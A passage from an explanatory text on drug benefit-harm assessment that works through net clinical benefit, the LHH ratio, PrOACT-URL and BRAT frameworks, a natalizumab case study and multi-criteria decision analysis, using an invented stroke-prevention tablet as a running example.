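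Subtraction avoids both problems. *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment* describes net clinical benefit as the total expected benefit minus the total expected harm. For the tablet, the natural unit is a stroke-equivalent, an amount of benefit or harm that matters as much as one stroke.

| Outcome over two years | Change per 1,000 people | Relative weight | Stroke-equivalents gained |
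|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 20 fewer | 1 | +20 |
| Major bleed | 8 more | 0.5 | −4 |
| Persistent nausea | 100 more | 0.02 | −2 |
| Net gain | | | +14 |

The harms cancel 30% of the benefit, leaving a net gain of 14 stroke-equivalents per thousand people who take the tablet. That is one for every 71 people, compared with an NNT of 50 before subtracting the harms.

A drug can also have the better ratio while helping fewer patients. *Clinical Relevance of Treatments for Acute Bipolar Disorder* compares treatments for bipolar depression by their effects on symptoms and sedation. Lamotrigine has an NNT of 12 and an NNH for sedation of 42, so its LHH is 3.5. Quetiapine's LHH is 1.0, and the published ranges imply that its NNT and NNH are both about 6. Per thousand patients, lamotrigine helps about 83 and sedates 24, while quetiapine helps 167 and sedates 167. If one case of sedation cancels a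 tenth of the benefit of one response, the net gain is 81 responses for lamotrigine and 150 for quetiapine. Lamotrigine has the larger net gain only if sedation cancels more than about 58% of a response.

In 2010, Holden responded to a report for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, that had found NNTs and NNHs unsuitable for regulatory decisions. The report's main objection was that the two numbers do not account for clinical relevance, so the benefit and harm are not necessarily equal when the NNT equals the NNH. The report also rejected Holden's weighted version because it relies on differences in probability. In decision theory, the correct quantity is expected utility, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, a number for how good or bad that outcome is.

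Holden replied that his methods do rely on expected utilities. The weighted sum does, because multiplying each change in risk by its weight and adding the results gives the change in expected utility, measured in strokes. This assumes that two events are equally bad whether they happen to one person or to two. The EMA report's objection is sound for the unweighted LHH but not for the weighted sum.

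One of the report's examples conflicts with its own standard. In the example, one drug lowers deaths from variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, from 100% to 90%, and another lowers deaths from pneumonia from 50% to 40%. Both have an NNT of 10, but according to the report, probably nobody would value them equally. Holden objects that nobody should compare NNTs across diseases. But if the deaths are equally bad and the survivors equally well off, the two drugs produce the same gain in expected utility. People may still prefer the first drug because it offers hope where there was none, but that preference departs from expected utility.

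### How bad would the nausea have to be?

A patient may not know whether a case of nausea is 0.02 or 0.05 times as bad as a stroke. It is often easier to calculate the break-even weight, at which taking the tablet is as good as not taking it, and ask whether the true weight is higher or lower. For every thousand people who take it, the tablet prevents the equivalent of 16 strokes, after subtracting the harm from bleeds, and causes 100 cases of nausea. The break-even weight for nausea is therefore 16 ÷ 100 = 0.16.

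Someone who accepts the weight for bleeding and thinks a stroke is worse than about six cases of persistent nausea should take the tablet. The true weight for nausea could be up to eight times the assumed 0.02 without changing the decision. The man who cooks for a living may still weight nausea above 0.16. With nausea at 0.02, the break-even weight for a major bleed is (20 − 2) ÷ 8 = 2.25, so a bleed would have to be more than twice as bad as a stroke to reverse the result.

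When a treatment has only one harm, its break-even weight is the LHH. If bleeding were the tablet's only side effect, an LHH of 2.5 would mean the tablet does more good than harm as long as a bleed is less than 2.5 times as bad as a stroke. Reading the ratio this way is more useful than just checking whether it exceeds 1.

### The same tablet for people at lower risk

The net gain of 14 applies to people with a 6% risk of stroke over two years. If the tablet prevents a third of strokes at every baseline risk, and its harms stay the same, the results for other groups are:

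| Two-year risk of stroke without the tablet | Strokes prevented per 1,000 | Harm in stroke-equivalents | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 40 | 6 | +34 |
| 6% | 20 | 6 | +14 |
| 1.8% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6% | 2 | 6 | −4 |

At a baseline risk of 0.6%, the calculation is 2 − 4 − 2 = −4, so the tablet does net harm. The weights and the relative effect on strokes are unchanged, but there are too few strokes to prevent. The break-even baseline risk is 1.8%.

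People at low risk of stroke may also bleed less, but at a stroke risk of 0.6% the tablet would have no net benefit even if it caused no bleeds, because the nausea alone offsets the two strokes prevented.

Holden's second method, minimum clinical efficacy, calculates how effective a drug must be to justify its harms. In a simple version for the tablet, the harms count as equivalent to 6 strokes per thousand people. At a 6% baseline risk, 60 strokes would be expected per thousand people, and the tablet would have to prevent at least 6 of them, or 10%, to offset its harms. At a 0.6% baseline risk, only 6 strokes would be expected, so it would have to prevent all of them.

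*How spreading mental health information can be (un‐) helpful* applies similar reasoning to campaigns that encourage people to seek a diagnosis. These campaigns can bring treatment to people who need it, but they can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases and people who do not have the disorder. Treatment may work less well in mild cases, and people who were misdiagnosed have no disorder to treat, but everyone treated is exposed to the side effects.

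### Two antipsychotics compared

Psychiatrists have published many comparisons using the LHH. *Lumateperone for the Treatment of Schizophrenia* (Citrome, Durgam and Edwards, 2023) uses three placebo-controlled trials to assess lumateperone, an antipsychotic that the FDA approved in 2019. Two of the trials also included risperidone, an older drug. The benefit was a response, an improvement of at least 20% or 30% on a standard symptom scale. Lumateperone's NNT was 9 at the 20% threshold and 8 at the 30% threshold, and risperidone's was 6 at both. The table uses the 30% threshold.

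| Harm, compared with placebo | Lumateperone NNH | Lumateperone LHH | Risperidone NNH | Risperidone LHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness or sedation | 8 | 1.0 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Weight gain of 7% or more | 122* | 15 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Stopping because of an adverse event | 389* | 49 | 29 | 4.8 |
| Akathisia (an urge to keep moving) | more common on placebo | none | 56* | 9.3 |

*Not statistically significant.

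The ratios strongly favour lumateperone except for sleepiness, but its largest ratios depend on differences too small to distinguish from zero. An NNH of 389 corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point, and a slightly different trial result could have made the ratio twice as large or impossible to calculate. The evidence that risperidone causes weight gain is firmer.

Benefits and harms were both measured against placebo, and the main figures cover about four weeks, but the benefit and harm figures came from different sets of trials. Citrome and colleagues calculated lumateperone's harms from all three trials and its benefit from the two in which it beat placebo. They left the third trial out of the main benefit calculation because patients on placebo had improved unusually often. Including it made the benefit smaller but still statistically significant. Risperidone's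 benefit came from one trial and its harms from two. The drug's maker, Intra-Cellular Therapies, funded the lumateperone analysis and employed some of its authors.

The two outcomes also differ in severity. Most cases of sleepiness were mild and none were severe, so many patients would presumably accept sleepiness in exchange for a response. An LHH of about 1 may therefore understate lumateperone's value. But four weeks is too short to reveal harms that develop slowly, and people with schizophrenia often take these drugs for years.

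The LHH is not meaningful when the harm is less common on the drug than on placebo. Citrome and colleagues left out lumateperone's ratio for akathisia for this reason. The more recent *Aripiprazole Once-Monthly for Patients Diagnosed With Schizophrenia* (Citrome, Bell Lynum and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumed NNH of 1,000 instead. In a trial of patients with acute symptoms, the monthly injection had an NNT of 5 for a response. Fewer patients on the drug than on placebo stopped treatment because of adverse events, which gave an NNH of −30. Replacing −30 with 1,000 produced an LHH of 200. The same substitution produced an LHH of 250 in a trial of relapse prevention.

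Citrome and colleagues concluded that patients on the drug were 200 times more likely to improve than to stop because of an adverse event. In the trial, 37% improved and 4.2% stopped, a ratio of about nine. The figure of 200 comes from the assumed NNH. The LHH in the same trial was 2.4 when the harm was any adverse event, and it would be 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 for weight gain of 7% or more.

The measure of harm also overlaps with the measure of benefit. The most common adverse events that made patients stop treatment were symptoms of schizophrenia, so a drug that controls those symptoms will reduce the number who stop. In the relapse trial, patients had been stable on the injection for at least 12 weeks before investigators randomly assigned some of them to placebo, so people who could not tolerate the drug were less likely to be in the trial.

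Harms close to zero cause similar problems even when no value is substituted. *Assessing the Benefit-Risk Ratio of Approved Treatments for Bipolar Depression* (Citrome, Tocco and colleagues, 2021) reports an LHH for response against weight gain of 5.8 for low doses of lurasidone and 1,110 for high doses. The high doses can hardly be 190 times better. When the harm was movement-related side effects, their LHH was lower than that of the low doses, at 3.2 against 8.

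### Severity, timing and overlap

The aripiprazole analysis repeats a rule of thumb that an NNT below 10 suggests a reasonably effective drug, and an NNH of 10 or more suggests a potentially well-tolerated one. By this rule, the invented tablet would not count as reasonably effective, because its NNT is 50, even though it prevents strokes, and a drug that killed one patient in 50 would count as potentially well tolerated. The rule may be adequate for choosing between drugs with mild side effects, but it can't replace a judgement about severity.

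Relative weights can account for severity only if they are based on how severe the events were. A stroke may cause a few days of weakness or permanent loss of speech. If the strokes the tablet prevents are mostly mild and the bleeds it causes are mostly severe, counting each bleed as half a stroke gives bleeds too little weight.

*When Does a Difference Make a Difference* (Citrome and Ketter, 2013) lists the effect of time among the things to consider when interpreting these numbers. Nausea may begin in the first week, whereas the benefit of preventing strokes builds up over two years. A patient can end the nausea by stopping the tablet, but the damage from a stroke may be permanent. People who stop within a month because they feel sick suffer little from the nausea, but they also lose the protection against strokes. Anyone who assigns a single weight to "persistent nausea" therefore has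 to assume how long patients put up with it.

Neither the LHH nor the weighted sum shows whether the same people get the benefit and the harm. In *Net Efficacy Adjusted for Risk (NEAR)*, Boada, Boada and colleagues (2008) proposed measuring how many patients respond to a drug without having an adverse reaction. They found that very few published trials reported the necessary data, so they estimated this number by multiplying the number of responders by the number of patients without a reaction and dividing by the total number of patients.

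If going two years without a stroke counts as a response, an estimated 960 × 850 ÷ 1,000 = 816 people on the tablet have neither a stroke nor persistent nausea, compared with 940 × 950 ÷ 1,000 = 893 on placebo. The tablet looks worse because this measure, like the LHH, treats the two events as equally bad.

The estimate also assumes that strokes and nausea occur independently. Depending on how far they overlap, the true number of people with neither could be from 810 to 850 on the tablet and from 890 to 940 on placebo. A trial could report the exact numbers, but it could not show whether the people who avoided a stroke because of the tablet were the ones who felt sick.

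## PrOACT-URL and BRAT: structuring the decision before any weighting

The invented tablet's net gain of 14 stroke-equivalents depends on earlier choices about who takes the tablet, what they would take instead, for how long, and which effects count. PrOACT-URL and BRAT are checklists for making these choices in order and recording them. The EMA adopted PrOACT-URL for its own assessments, and the American drug industry developed BRAT. Users of either framework state the decision and list the important outcomes before weighting any of them.

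People who skip this stage may disagree without realising it. When the EMA interviewed drug assessors about what they meant by a benefit, the answers included "something positive" and "a decent primary endpoint", according to slides by Beyer (2012). A primary endpoint is a trial's main outcome and may be a laboratory value, so an assessor who gave the second answer could see a benefit in a drug that makes nobody feel better or live longer.

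### What goes wrong without an agreed list

Leaving an outcome off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, as Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report*. If an analyst left out the tablet's nausea, its estimated harms would fall from 6 to 4 stroke-equivalents per thousand people, and the break-even baseline risk would fall from 1.8% to 1.2%. The analyst would then recommend the tablet to people whose baseline risk of stroke is between 1.2% and 1.8%, even though it does them net harm.

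The opposite mistake is to count an event twice, which can easily happen with a bleed inside the skull. Sullivan, Zorenyi and colleagues (2023), in *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, write that avoiding this matters most when analysts calculate a net benefit. Suppose two of the tablet's eight extra major bleeds were inside the skull and the investigators had also recorded them as strokes. The figure of 20 strokes prevented would already account for those two, so subtracting them again as bleeds would understate the net gain by one stroke-equivalent.

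A list can also be biased if the people writing it have already seen the results. Nixon (2013), in *IMI PROTECT Case Study*, warns that changing the outcomes in response to the data could distort the balance. A company that found 100 extra cases of nausea might decide that nausea is easy to manage and drop it from the list. That could be reasonable, but outsiders can judge it only if the company recorded what it removed and why. IMI PROTECT's *Planning* recommends keeping such a record, starting with every effect that might matter and then narrowing the list to those that could affect the balance.

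### The eight steps of PrOACT-URL

PrOACT-URL comes from *Smart Choices* (1999), a general guide to decision-making by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, and its name is made up of the initials of its steps. The EMA began a project on benefit-risk methods in 2009, reviewed three frameworks and 18 quantitative approaches, and chose to develop this one. The EMA project team's 2012 report adapts the steps to medicines:

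1. **Problem.** Describe the medicine, the disease, the patients and the person or body making the decision. Say whether the main difficulty is uncertainty, conflicting effects or both.
2. **Objectives.** State the aim, and choose the favourable and unfavourable effects by which to judge the options. Define each effect and its unit of measurement.
3. **Alternatives.** List the options, such as different doses, a placebo or another drug. For a drug already on sale, they may include restricting its use, limiting the length of treatment or suspending it.
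4. **Consequences.** Record the size of every effect under every option in an effects table.
5. **Trade-offs.** Judge whether the favourable effects outweigh the unfavourable ones, and explain why.
6. **Uncertainty.** Consider possible biases, unrepresentative trials and harms that nobody has yet observed, and decide how far they weaken the judgement in step 5.
7. **Risk tolerance.** Decide how much risk is acceptable for this product. A regulator may accept more if the disease is rare or has no other treatment.
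8. **Linked decisions.** Check that the decision is consistent with similar past ones, and consider what precedent it sets.

The first five steps use the effects as measured, and the last three may change the conclusion. For the tablet, an assessor would weigh 8 extra major bleeds per thousand people at step 5, then consider at step 6 that the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 fewer to 18 more.

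### A value tree and an effects table for the tablet

A value tree is a diagram of the benefits and harms that count in the decision, grouped by kind. The tablet's tree is small:

- **Benefits**
  - Circulation: fewer strokes
- **Harms**
  - Bleeding: more major bleeds
  - Digestion: more persistent nausea

The tree contains no results. IMI PROTECT's *BRAT value tree* cautions that readers may assume that every outcome on the tree is equally important. It also notes that trees tend to have more harms than benefits, because the benefits are usually fixed in advance while the harms include ones that are only suspected. An inexperienced reader may take the longer list of harms as a sign that the drug is dangerous.

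The effects table adds the data. The EMA team's instructions are to select the effects that could alter the balance, describe them so that a non-expert can understand them, set a realistic range for each, identify the options, enter the results and note what remains uncertain. For the tablet, with definitions and ranges chosen for the example, the table is:

| Effect | Definition | Best to worst | Placebo | Tablet | Remaining uncertainty |
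|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Any stroke within two years, including a bleed inside the skull | 0% to 10% | 6% | 4% | The true reduction may be close to zero; severity not recorded |
| Major bleed | A bleed outside the skull that needs hospital treatment, within two years | 0% to 5% | 1% | 1.8% | Chance could explain the difference |
| Persistent nausea | Nausea on most days for at least four weeks, within two years | 0% to 20% | 5% | 15% | Unclear how many people would stop the tablet |

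The definitions put each bleed in only one row. The ranges help readers judge the size of a change, since a three-point rise means more on a 10-point scale than on a 100-point one. They also matter if someone later assigns weights.

An effects table can include a concern for which there are no data. The EMA team's example for belimumab, a drug for lupus, has a row for tumours and rare infections that the drug might cause because of how it works. The row contains scores based on judgement, from 100 for placebo down to 0 for the higher dose.

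Another of the team's examples, a table for the thyroid cancer drug vandetanib, could easily lead to double counting. It uses two rows to report how long patients live without their cancer growing. One row gives the median, 30.5 months against 19.3 on placebo, and the other gives a relative measure of the same benefit. Including both is harmless if the table is only read, but anyone who weighted the rows and added them up would count the benefit twice.

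### The six steps of BRAT

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug industry's trade association, set up its Benefit-Risk Action Team (BRAT) in 2006. Coplan and colleagues published the team's framework in 2011. In the same year Levitan, Andrews and colleagues (2011), in *Application of the BRAT framework to case studies*, called it "a work in progress". Thirteen companies tried it out, according to Pink Sheet's *International Group Finds Harmony In Benefit-Risk Assessment Framework*. It has six steps:

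1. **Define the decision context:** the drug, dose, patients, comparator, time period and point of view, such as that of a regulator or a patient.
2. **Identify the outcomes:** build a first value tree, and record why each outcome is in or out.
3. **Identify and extract the source data:** collect the results in a data source table, with references and notes.
4. **Customise the framework:** revise the tree and the definitions after reviewing the data.
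5. **Assess the importance of each outcome:** apply any rankings or weights.
6. **Display and interpret the results:** present them in tables and charts, question them, and fill any gaps.

A data source table has a row for each outcome in each study, so that a reader can trace each figure back to its trial. The team condenses this into a summary table, which gives each outcome's rate under the drug and the comparator, and the difference between them. A forest plot then shows these differences as points, with lines for their confidence intervals. On the tablet's plot, nausea would lie far to the harmful side of zero. The line for major bleeds would cross zero, and the line for strokes would stop just short of it on the beneficial side.

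BRAT's designers deliberately kept benefits and harms separate. IMI PROTECT's *PhRMA BRAT* explains that they wanted to avoid complex statistical models that readers might not understand. They may not have decided this from the start. In slides by Colopy and Ryan (2010), the last of the six steps was to "quantify" and interpret the results, but the published version replaces "quantify" with "display".

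Companies have not always used the whole framework. Sullivan and colleagues, describing AstraZeneca's methods, report that the company used to apply it mostly to produce forest plots late in a drug's development. AstraZeneca now starts when a drug is first given to people, while there is still time to change what later trials measure. It generally lists only two or three benefits and six to eight risks. A short list is easier to read and reduces overlap, but it makes the choice of what to omit more important.

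### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

PROTECT was a European partnership of universities, regulators and drug companies, coordinated by the EMA, that ran from 2009 to 2015. One of its groups tested benefit-risk methods on real drugs, including natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug whose temporary withdrawal was discussed earlier. Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the infection that prompted the withdrawal, occurs when a common virus becomes active in people with weakened immune defences. It can cause severe disability or death.

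Natalizumab returned to the American market and gained European approval in 2006, but further cases followed. By January 2010, doctors had confirmed 31 worldwide, 23 of them in patients who had taken the drug for more than two years. The EMA's committee for human medicines reviewed the evidence and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Nixon and colleagues, most of whom worked for drug companies, later used the case to try out both frameworks. Their exercise did not influence the regulators' decisions.

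The team considered whether regulators should have approved natalizumab, and whether they should have kept it on the market after the new cases. The alternatives were placebo and two older drugs, interferon beta-1a and glatiramer acetate. The value tree had three benefits (fewer relapses, slower progression of disability and convenience) and eight risks. The team left out outcomes that overlapped with others, that it thought irrelevant to regulators or that doctors could easily manage. It wanted to include quality of life and life expectancy, but the trials had no comparable data on them for all the drugs.

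The main results against placebo were:

| Outcome over two years | Natalizumab, per 1,000 | Placebo, per 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relapse | 280 | 540 | 260 fewer |
| Progression of disability | 110 | 230 | 120 fewer |
| PML | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 more |
| Reaction to the infusion or injection | 236 | 180 | 56 more |
| Raised liver enzymes | 50 | 40 | 10 more |

No trial had compared natalizumab directly with the older drugs, so the team estimated what each would have achieved in the natalizumab trial. In the interferon trial, 62% of patients on the drug and 74% on placebo had a relapse. Multiplying the 54% relapse rate on placebo in the natalizumab trial by 0.62 ÷ 0.74 gives an estimate of 45% for interferon. This assumes the relative effect is the same in both groups of patients, which is doubtful because European regulators had approved natalizumab largely for people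 whose disease remained active despite interferon, and interferon may do less for them.

The results depended heavily on the comparator. Natalizumab prevented disability progression in 120 patients per thousand compared with placebo, but in only 30 per thousand compared with interferon. Flu-like reactions were listed as a risk, but natalizumab caused about 209 fewer per thousand patients than interferon, so they counted as a benefit in that comparison.

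The structure did not prevent errors in the data. The summary table gives 80 reactivations of serious herpes infections per thousand patients on natalizumab and 70 on placebo, but the data source table records none in either group. For allergic reactions, the summary table gives 90 per thousand on natalizumab and 40 on placebo, but the source table gives 40 and none. These discrepancies would hardly have changed the team's overall result. But readers can find them because BRAT requires both tables.

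### What the structure left open

PML was the reason for the exercise, but its 1.5 cases are practically invisible on the forest plot, whose scale has to be wide enough for 260 fewer relapses. The plot also doesn't show that PML can kill or that an infusion reaction usually passes. Nixon and colleagues concluded that they could not balance a rare, very serious harm against common benefits without weights.

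Two representatives of a patients' organisation supplied the weights, judging one case of PML to be as bad as ten progressions of disability. The 1.5 cases per thousand patients therefore counted as 15 progressions, compared with the 120 that natalizumab prevented. With those weights, natalizumab ranked above placebo and both older drugs, before and after the new cases. PML would have had to affect 12 patients per thousand, eight times the estimated rate, to cancel the benefit for disability alone.

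It is hard to know how far to trust this result. IMI PROTECT's *What are the key messages?* observes that rare, serious harms get less weight when a decision is broken into parts than when people judge it as a whole. These harms are the usual reason regulators withdraw drugs. Nixon and colleagues left open which approach is better. People tend to overestimate the chance of rare events, which favours the structured calculation, but the team also suspected that its way of asking for weights had understated the seriousness of PML.

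IMI PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?* calls the choice of time period the hardest issue in the case. The team used two years because the main trials lasted that long, but the risk of PML rises after two years of treatment. When Nixon presented the case later in 2013, the period for PML was five years, but the rate was still 1.5 per thousand, so the longer period added no information about later cases.

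The table also averages over patients whose risks differ widely. According to the NHS's *European Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee PRAC update recommendations*, patients are at higher risk if they have antibodies to the virus, have taken natalizumab for more than two years and have previously used drugs that suppress the immune system. Nixon and colleagues knew that an antibody test was becoming available but had too little public information to include it. A separate effects table for each risk group would be more useful to a patient than the average.

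### How the two frameworks compare

PROTECT concluded that the frameworks are essentially the same. Nixon and colleagues matched their steps as follows:

| BRAT | PrOACT-URL |
|---|---|
| Define the decision context | Problem; alternatives |
| Identify the outcomes | Objectives |
| Extract the source data | Consequences |
| Customise the framework | No equivalent |
| Assess importance | Trade-offs |
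| Display and interpret | Uncertainty; risk tolerance; linked decisions |

The last row overstates BRAT's coverage. BRAT's sixth step is to check and interpret the results, with no instruction to consider how much risk is acceptable or whether the decision fits with earlier ones. PrOACT-URL has a separate step for each. The natalizumab team skipped both steps because its exercise stood alone, so the case provides little evidence about their value. They probably matter most to a regulator, which has to justify treating two similar drugs differently.

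BRAT's main addition is the customising step, which Nixon and colleagues found especially helpful because they had to revise their outcomes and data repeatedly. A team could also use this step to change its outcomes to suit the results, so a record of changes is essential. BRAT's tables and software make the evidence easy to trace, but they work best for events that either happen or don't. Nixon's team had to leave the convenience row blank because a monthly hospital infusion and a daily injection at home can't be expressed as events per thousand patients. An effects table can hold such information in words.

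### Is a structured list enough?

Critics say that a framework without weights leaves the most important judgement hidden. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, argue that expert panels have traditionally made trade-offs without stating them, and that regulators should use a model to quantify these trade-offs. Phillips had helped to develop such models in the EMA's project, so the recommendation comes partly from one of their developers.

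Natalizumab illustrates the criticism. Suppose a committee looks only at disability and PML and decides that the drug is better than placebo. It has implied that one case of PML is less than 80 times as bad as one progression of disability, since 120 ÷ 1.5 = 80. If it also prefers natalizumab to interferon on the same two outcomes, the limit falls to 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20. If the committee gives only its verdict, it may never notice that it has accepted these limits, and nobody else can question them.

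Defenders of the simpler approach reply that many decisions do not need a model. The EMA team thought PrOACT-URL alone might be enough in some cases and a full model was most useful for difficult or contentious ones, where the balance could tip either way. In *EMA benefit/risk project*, Pignatti similarly describes the effects table as a candidate for general use and the quantitative method as suited to specific situations. Nixon and colleagues found value trees and summary tables useful even without calculations. Weights can also seem more precise than they are if the people who supply them have never experienced the harm.

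Whether the effects table is enough to judge the tablet depends on the risk of stroke. At a 12% risk, most assessors could probably reach a verdict from the table alone. Near the break-even risk of 1.8%, they would also have to decide how many cases of nausea are as bad as one stroke.

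## Multi-criteria decision analysis step by step

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) scores each option on every effect that matters, weights the effects and adds up the weighted scores. It starts from an effects table like the one for the invented tablet, which lists strokes, major bleeds and persistent nausea in separate rows. The tablet and the placebo each get a single total, and the option with the higher total has the better balance of benefit and harm, given the weights.

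Keeney and Raiffa set out the theory behind multi-criteria decision analysis in a 1976 book on decisions with several conflicting aims. The method has since become the most widely discussed way of calculating a drug's benefit-risk balance. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* (Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.7% of the 83 documents in a recent review mentioned it. The Markov model, which follows patients through successive states of health, came second with 21.7%.

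MCDA is a family of methods, but most applications in health care use the additive model, according to Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making*. The formula is a weighted sum:

Overall value = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weightₙ × scoreₙ)

Each criterion is one effect, such as strokes. An option's score, usually from 0 to 100, shows how well it does on that effect. A criterion's weight shows how much its whole range matters compared with the ranges of the other criteria, and the weights add up to 1.

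Some decisions need no weights. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* includes an early check for dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. IMI PROTECT's *Analysis* gives the example of two hypothetical obesity drugs. The first lowers cholesterol and produces weight loss in more patients than the second, and causes less nausea and fewer ulcers, so any sensible set of weights would favour it. The invented tablet doesn't dominate placebo, because it prevents strokes but causes bleeds and nausea.

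### Choosing a range for each criterion

The analyst first sets a best and a worst value for each criterion. Marsh and colleagues distinguish fixed ranges, which cover anything that could realistically happen, from local ranges, which run from the best to the worst result among the options under comparison. Local ranges are adequate for a single decision, but an organisation that wants to reuse its model for later drugs needs fixed ones.

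For the tablet, the fixed ranges per 1,000 people over two years are 0 to 100 strokes, 0 to 20 major bleeds and 0 to 200 cases of persistent nausea. The bleeding range is narrower than the one in the earlier effects table, which went up to 5%, or 50 per 1,000.

A range of 0 to 20 bleeds keeps the arithmetic simple but is a little too narrow for real use. Marsh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a range should include the 95% confidence interval of each option's result. The tablet group had 18 bleeds per 1,000 people, with an interval from about 10 to 26. The scoring formula in *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection* gives zero to every result beyond the worst end of the range, so 26 bleeds would score no worse than 20.

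### Turning outcomes into scores

A value function converts each result into a score, with 0 for the worst end of the range and 100 for the best. The simplest value function is a straight line. For a criterion on which fewer events are better, the formula is:

Score = 100 × (worst − result) ÷ (worst − best)

The tablet's score for strokes is therefore 100 × (100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 0) = 60. The other scores follow in the same way:

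| Outcome per 1,000 people | Range, best to worst | Tablet result | Tablet score | Placebo result | Placebo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 to 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Major bleed | 0 to 20 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Persistent nausea | 0 to 200 | 150 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

A high score is good on every row, including the harms. Placebo scores 75 for nausea because few people taking it felt sick.

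The straight line is appropriate only if reducing strokes from 100 to 90 is worth as much as reducing them from 10 to 0. Marsh and colleagues consider this more likely when the criterion matters in itself, such as the number of lives saved, or when the range is small. The straight line suits the tablet because each stroke happens to a different person, and preventing the last is as valuable as preventing the first.

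A criterion that counts repeated events in the same patient may need a nonlinear value function. In *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*, Angelis and Phillips describe a model that European drug assessors built in 2011 for the lupus drug belimumab. One criterion was the number of severe flares a patient has each year, from 0 to 5. The assessors' value function deducted 10 points for one flare, 30 for two and 40 for three, then levelled off, so the second flare lowered the score more than the first.

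To draw such a curve, an analyst can ask which result lies halfway in value between the two ends of the range, and score that result 50. Asking the same question about each half adds more points to the curve. Marsh and colleagues call this the bisection method.

### Weighting the swings

The scores for strokes and nausea are not yet comparable. Ten points for strokes represent 10 strokes per 1,000 people, while ten points for nausea represent 20 people per 1,000 feeling sick. Weights put the points on a common scale, much as an exchange rate does for two currencies.

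The standard method is swing weighting. It begins with an imaginary option that has the worst result on every criterion, with 100 strokes, 20 major bleeds and 200 cases of nausea per 1,000 people. The participants choose the criterion they would most like to move from worst to best. If they choose strokes, the swing from 100 strokes to none gets a weight of 100. They then judge how much each other swing matters compared with that one. According to Angelis and Phillips, the facilitator of the belimumab session asked, "How big is the difference and how much do you care about that difference?"

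For the tablet, the earlier relative weights already contain the answers. A major bleed counts as half a stroke and a case of nausea as 0.02 of a stroke, so the swing weights are:

- Strokes: 100 × 1 = 100.
- Major bleeds: 20 × 0.5 = 10.
- Persistent nausea: 200 × 0.02 = 4.

These add up to 114. Dividing each by 114 gives the normalised weights 0.877, 0.088 and 0.035.

One bleed is half as bad as one stroke, but the weight for bleeding is only a tenth of the weight for strokes because the bleeding swing covers 20 events and the stroke swing covers 100. Angelis and Phillips stress that a weight measures the value of moving from one end of a particular range to the other, not how important a criterion is in general.

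### Adding up

Multiplying each score by its weight gives the totals:

| Criterion | Weight | Tablet: weight × score | Placebo: weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.877 | 52.6 | 35.1 |
| Major bleed | 0.088 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Persistent nausea | 0.035 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Total | 1 | 54.4 | 42.1 |

The tablet scores 12.3 points higher, which is the earlier net gain of 14 stroke-equivalents on a different scale. Moving from the worst end of all three ranges to the best is worth 114 stroke-equivalents per 1,000 people, which equals 100 points in the model. A gain of 14 is therefore 14 ÷ 114 × 100, or 12.3 points.

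The two results agree because, as IMI PROTECT points out, the weighted number needed to treat is a special case of MCDA in which every outcome either happens or doesn't and every value function is a straight line. For the tablet, the longer calculation therefore adds nothing to the result.

MCDA is more useful when the effects come in different forms. The natalizumab team, for example, could have scored each drug's convenience from 0 to 100 instead of leaving that row blank. The belimumab assessors made a similar judgement about harms that nobody had yet observed, and their model combined it with percentages of patients and a rate of flares per year.

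### The range error

Suppose a colleague widens the bleeding range to 0 to 100, to match the range for strokes, and keeps the old weights. The tablet's score for bleeding rises from 10 to 82, and placebo's rises from 50 to 90, so the difference shrinks from 40 points to 8. With the same weight of 0.088, bleeding now reduces the tablet's lead by 0.7 points instead of 3.5, and the lead grows from 12.3 to about 15.1.

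The weight of 0.088 was the value of avoiding 20 bleeds, but the new model applies it to avoiding 100. Each bleed therefore counts as a tenth of a stroke instead of half a stroke, even though neither the trial nor anyone's opinion of bleeding has changed.

The correct swing weight for the wider range is 100 × 0.5 = 50. The three weights then add up to 154, giving normalised weights of 0.649, 0.325 and 0.026. The tablet leads by 9.1 points (14 ÷ 154), which represents the same 14 stroke-equivalents as before.

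The error doesn't change the conclusion at a 6% baseline risk of stroke, but it does for some people at lower risk. Weighting a bleed at 0.1 of a stroke lowers the tablet's calculated harms from 6 to 2.8 stroke-equivalents per 1,000 people, and the break-even baseline risk from 1.8% to 0.84%. Using the faulty model would mean recommending the tablet to everyone whose baseline risk is between those two figures, although the tablet does them net harm.

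People make a similar mistake when they rate the importance of each effect without seeing the ranges. A panel might rate strokes 10 out of 10, major bleeds 7 and nausea 3, which gives normalised weights of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. With the original ranges, placebo would beat the tablet by 48.8 to 37.3. Probably nobody on the panel believes that one bleed is as bad as 3.5 strokes, but the weights imply it, because 35 points cover only 20 bleeds while 50 points cover 100 strokes.

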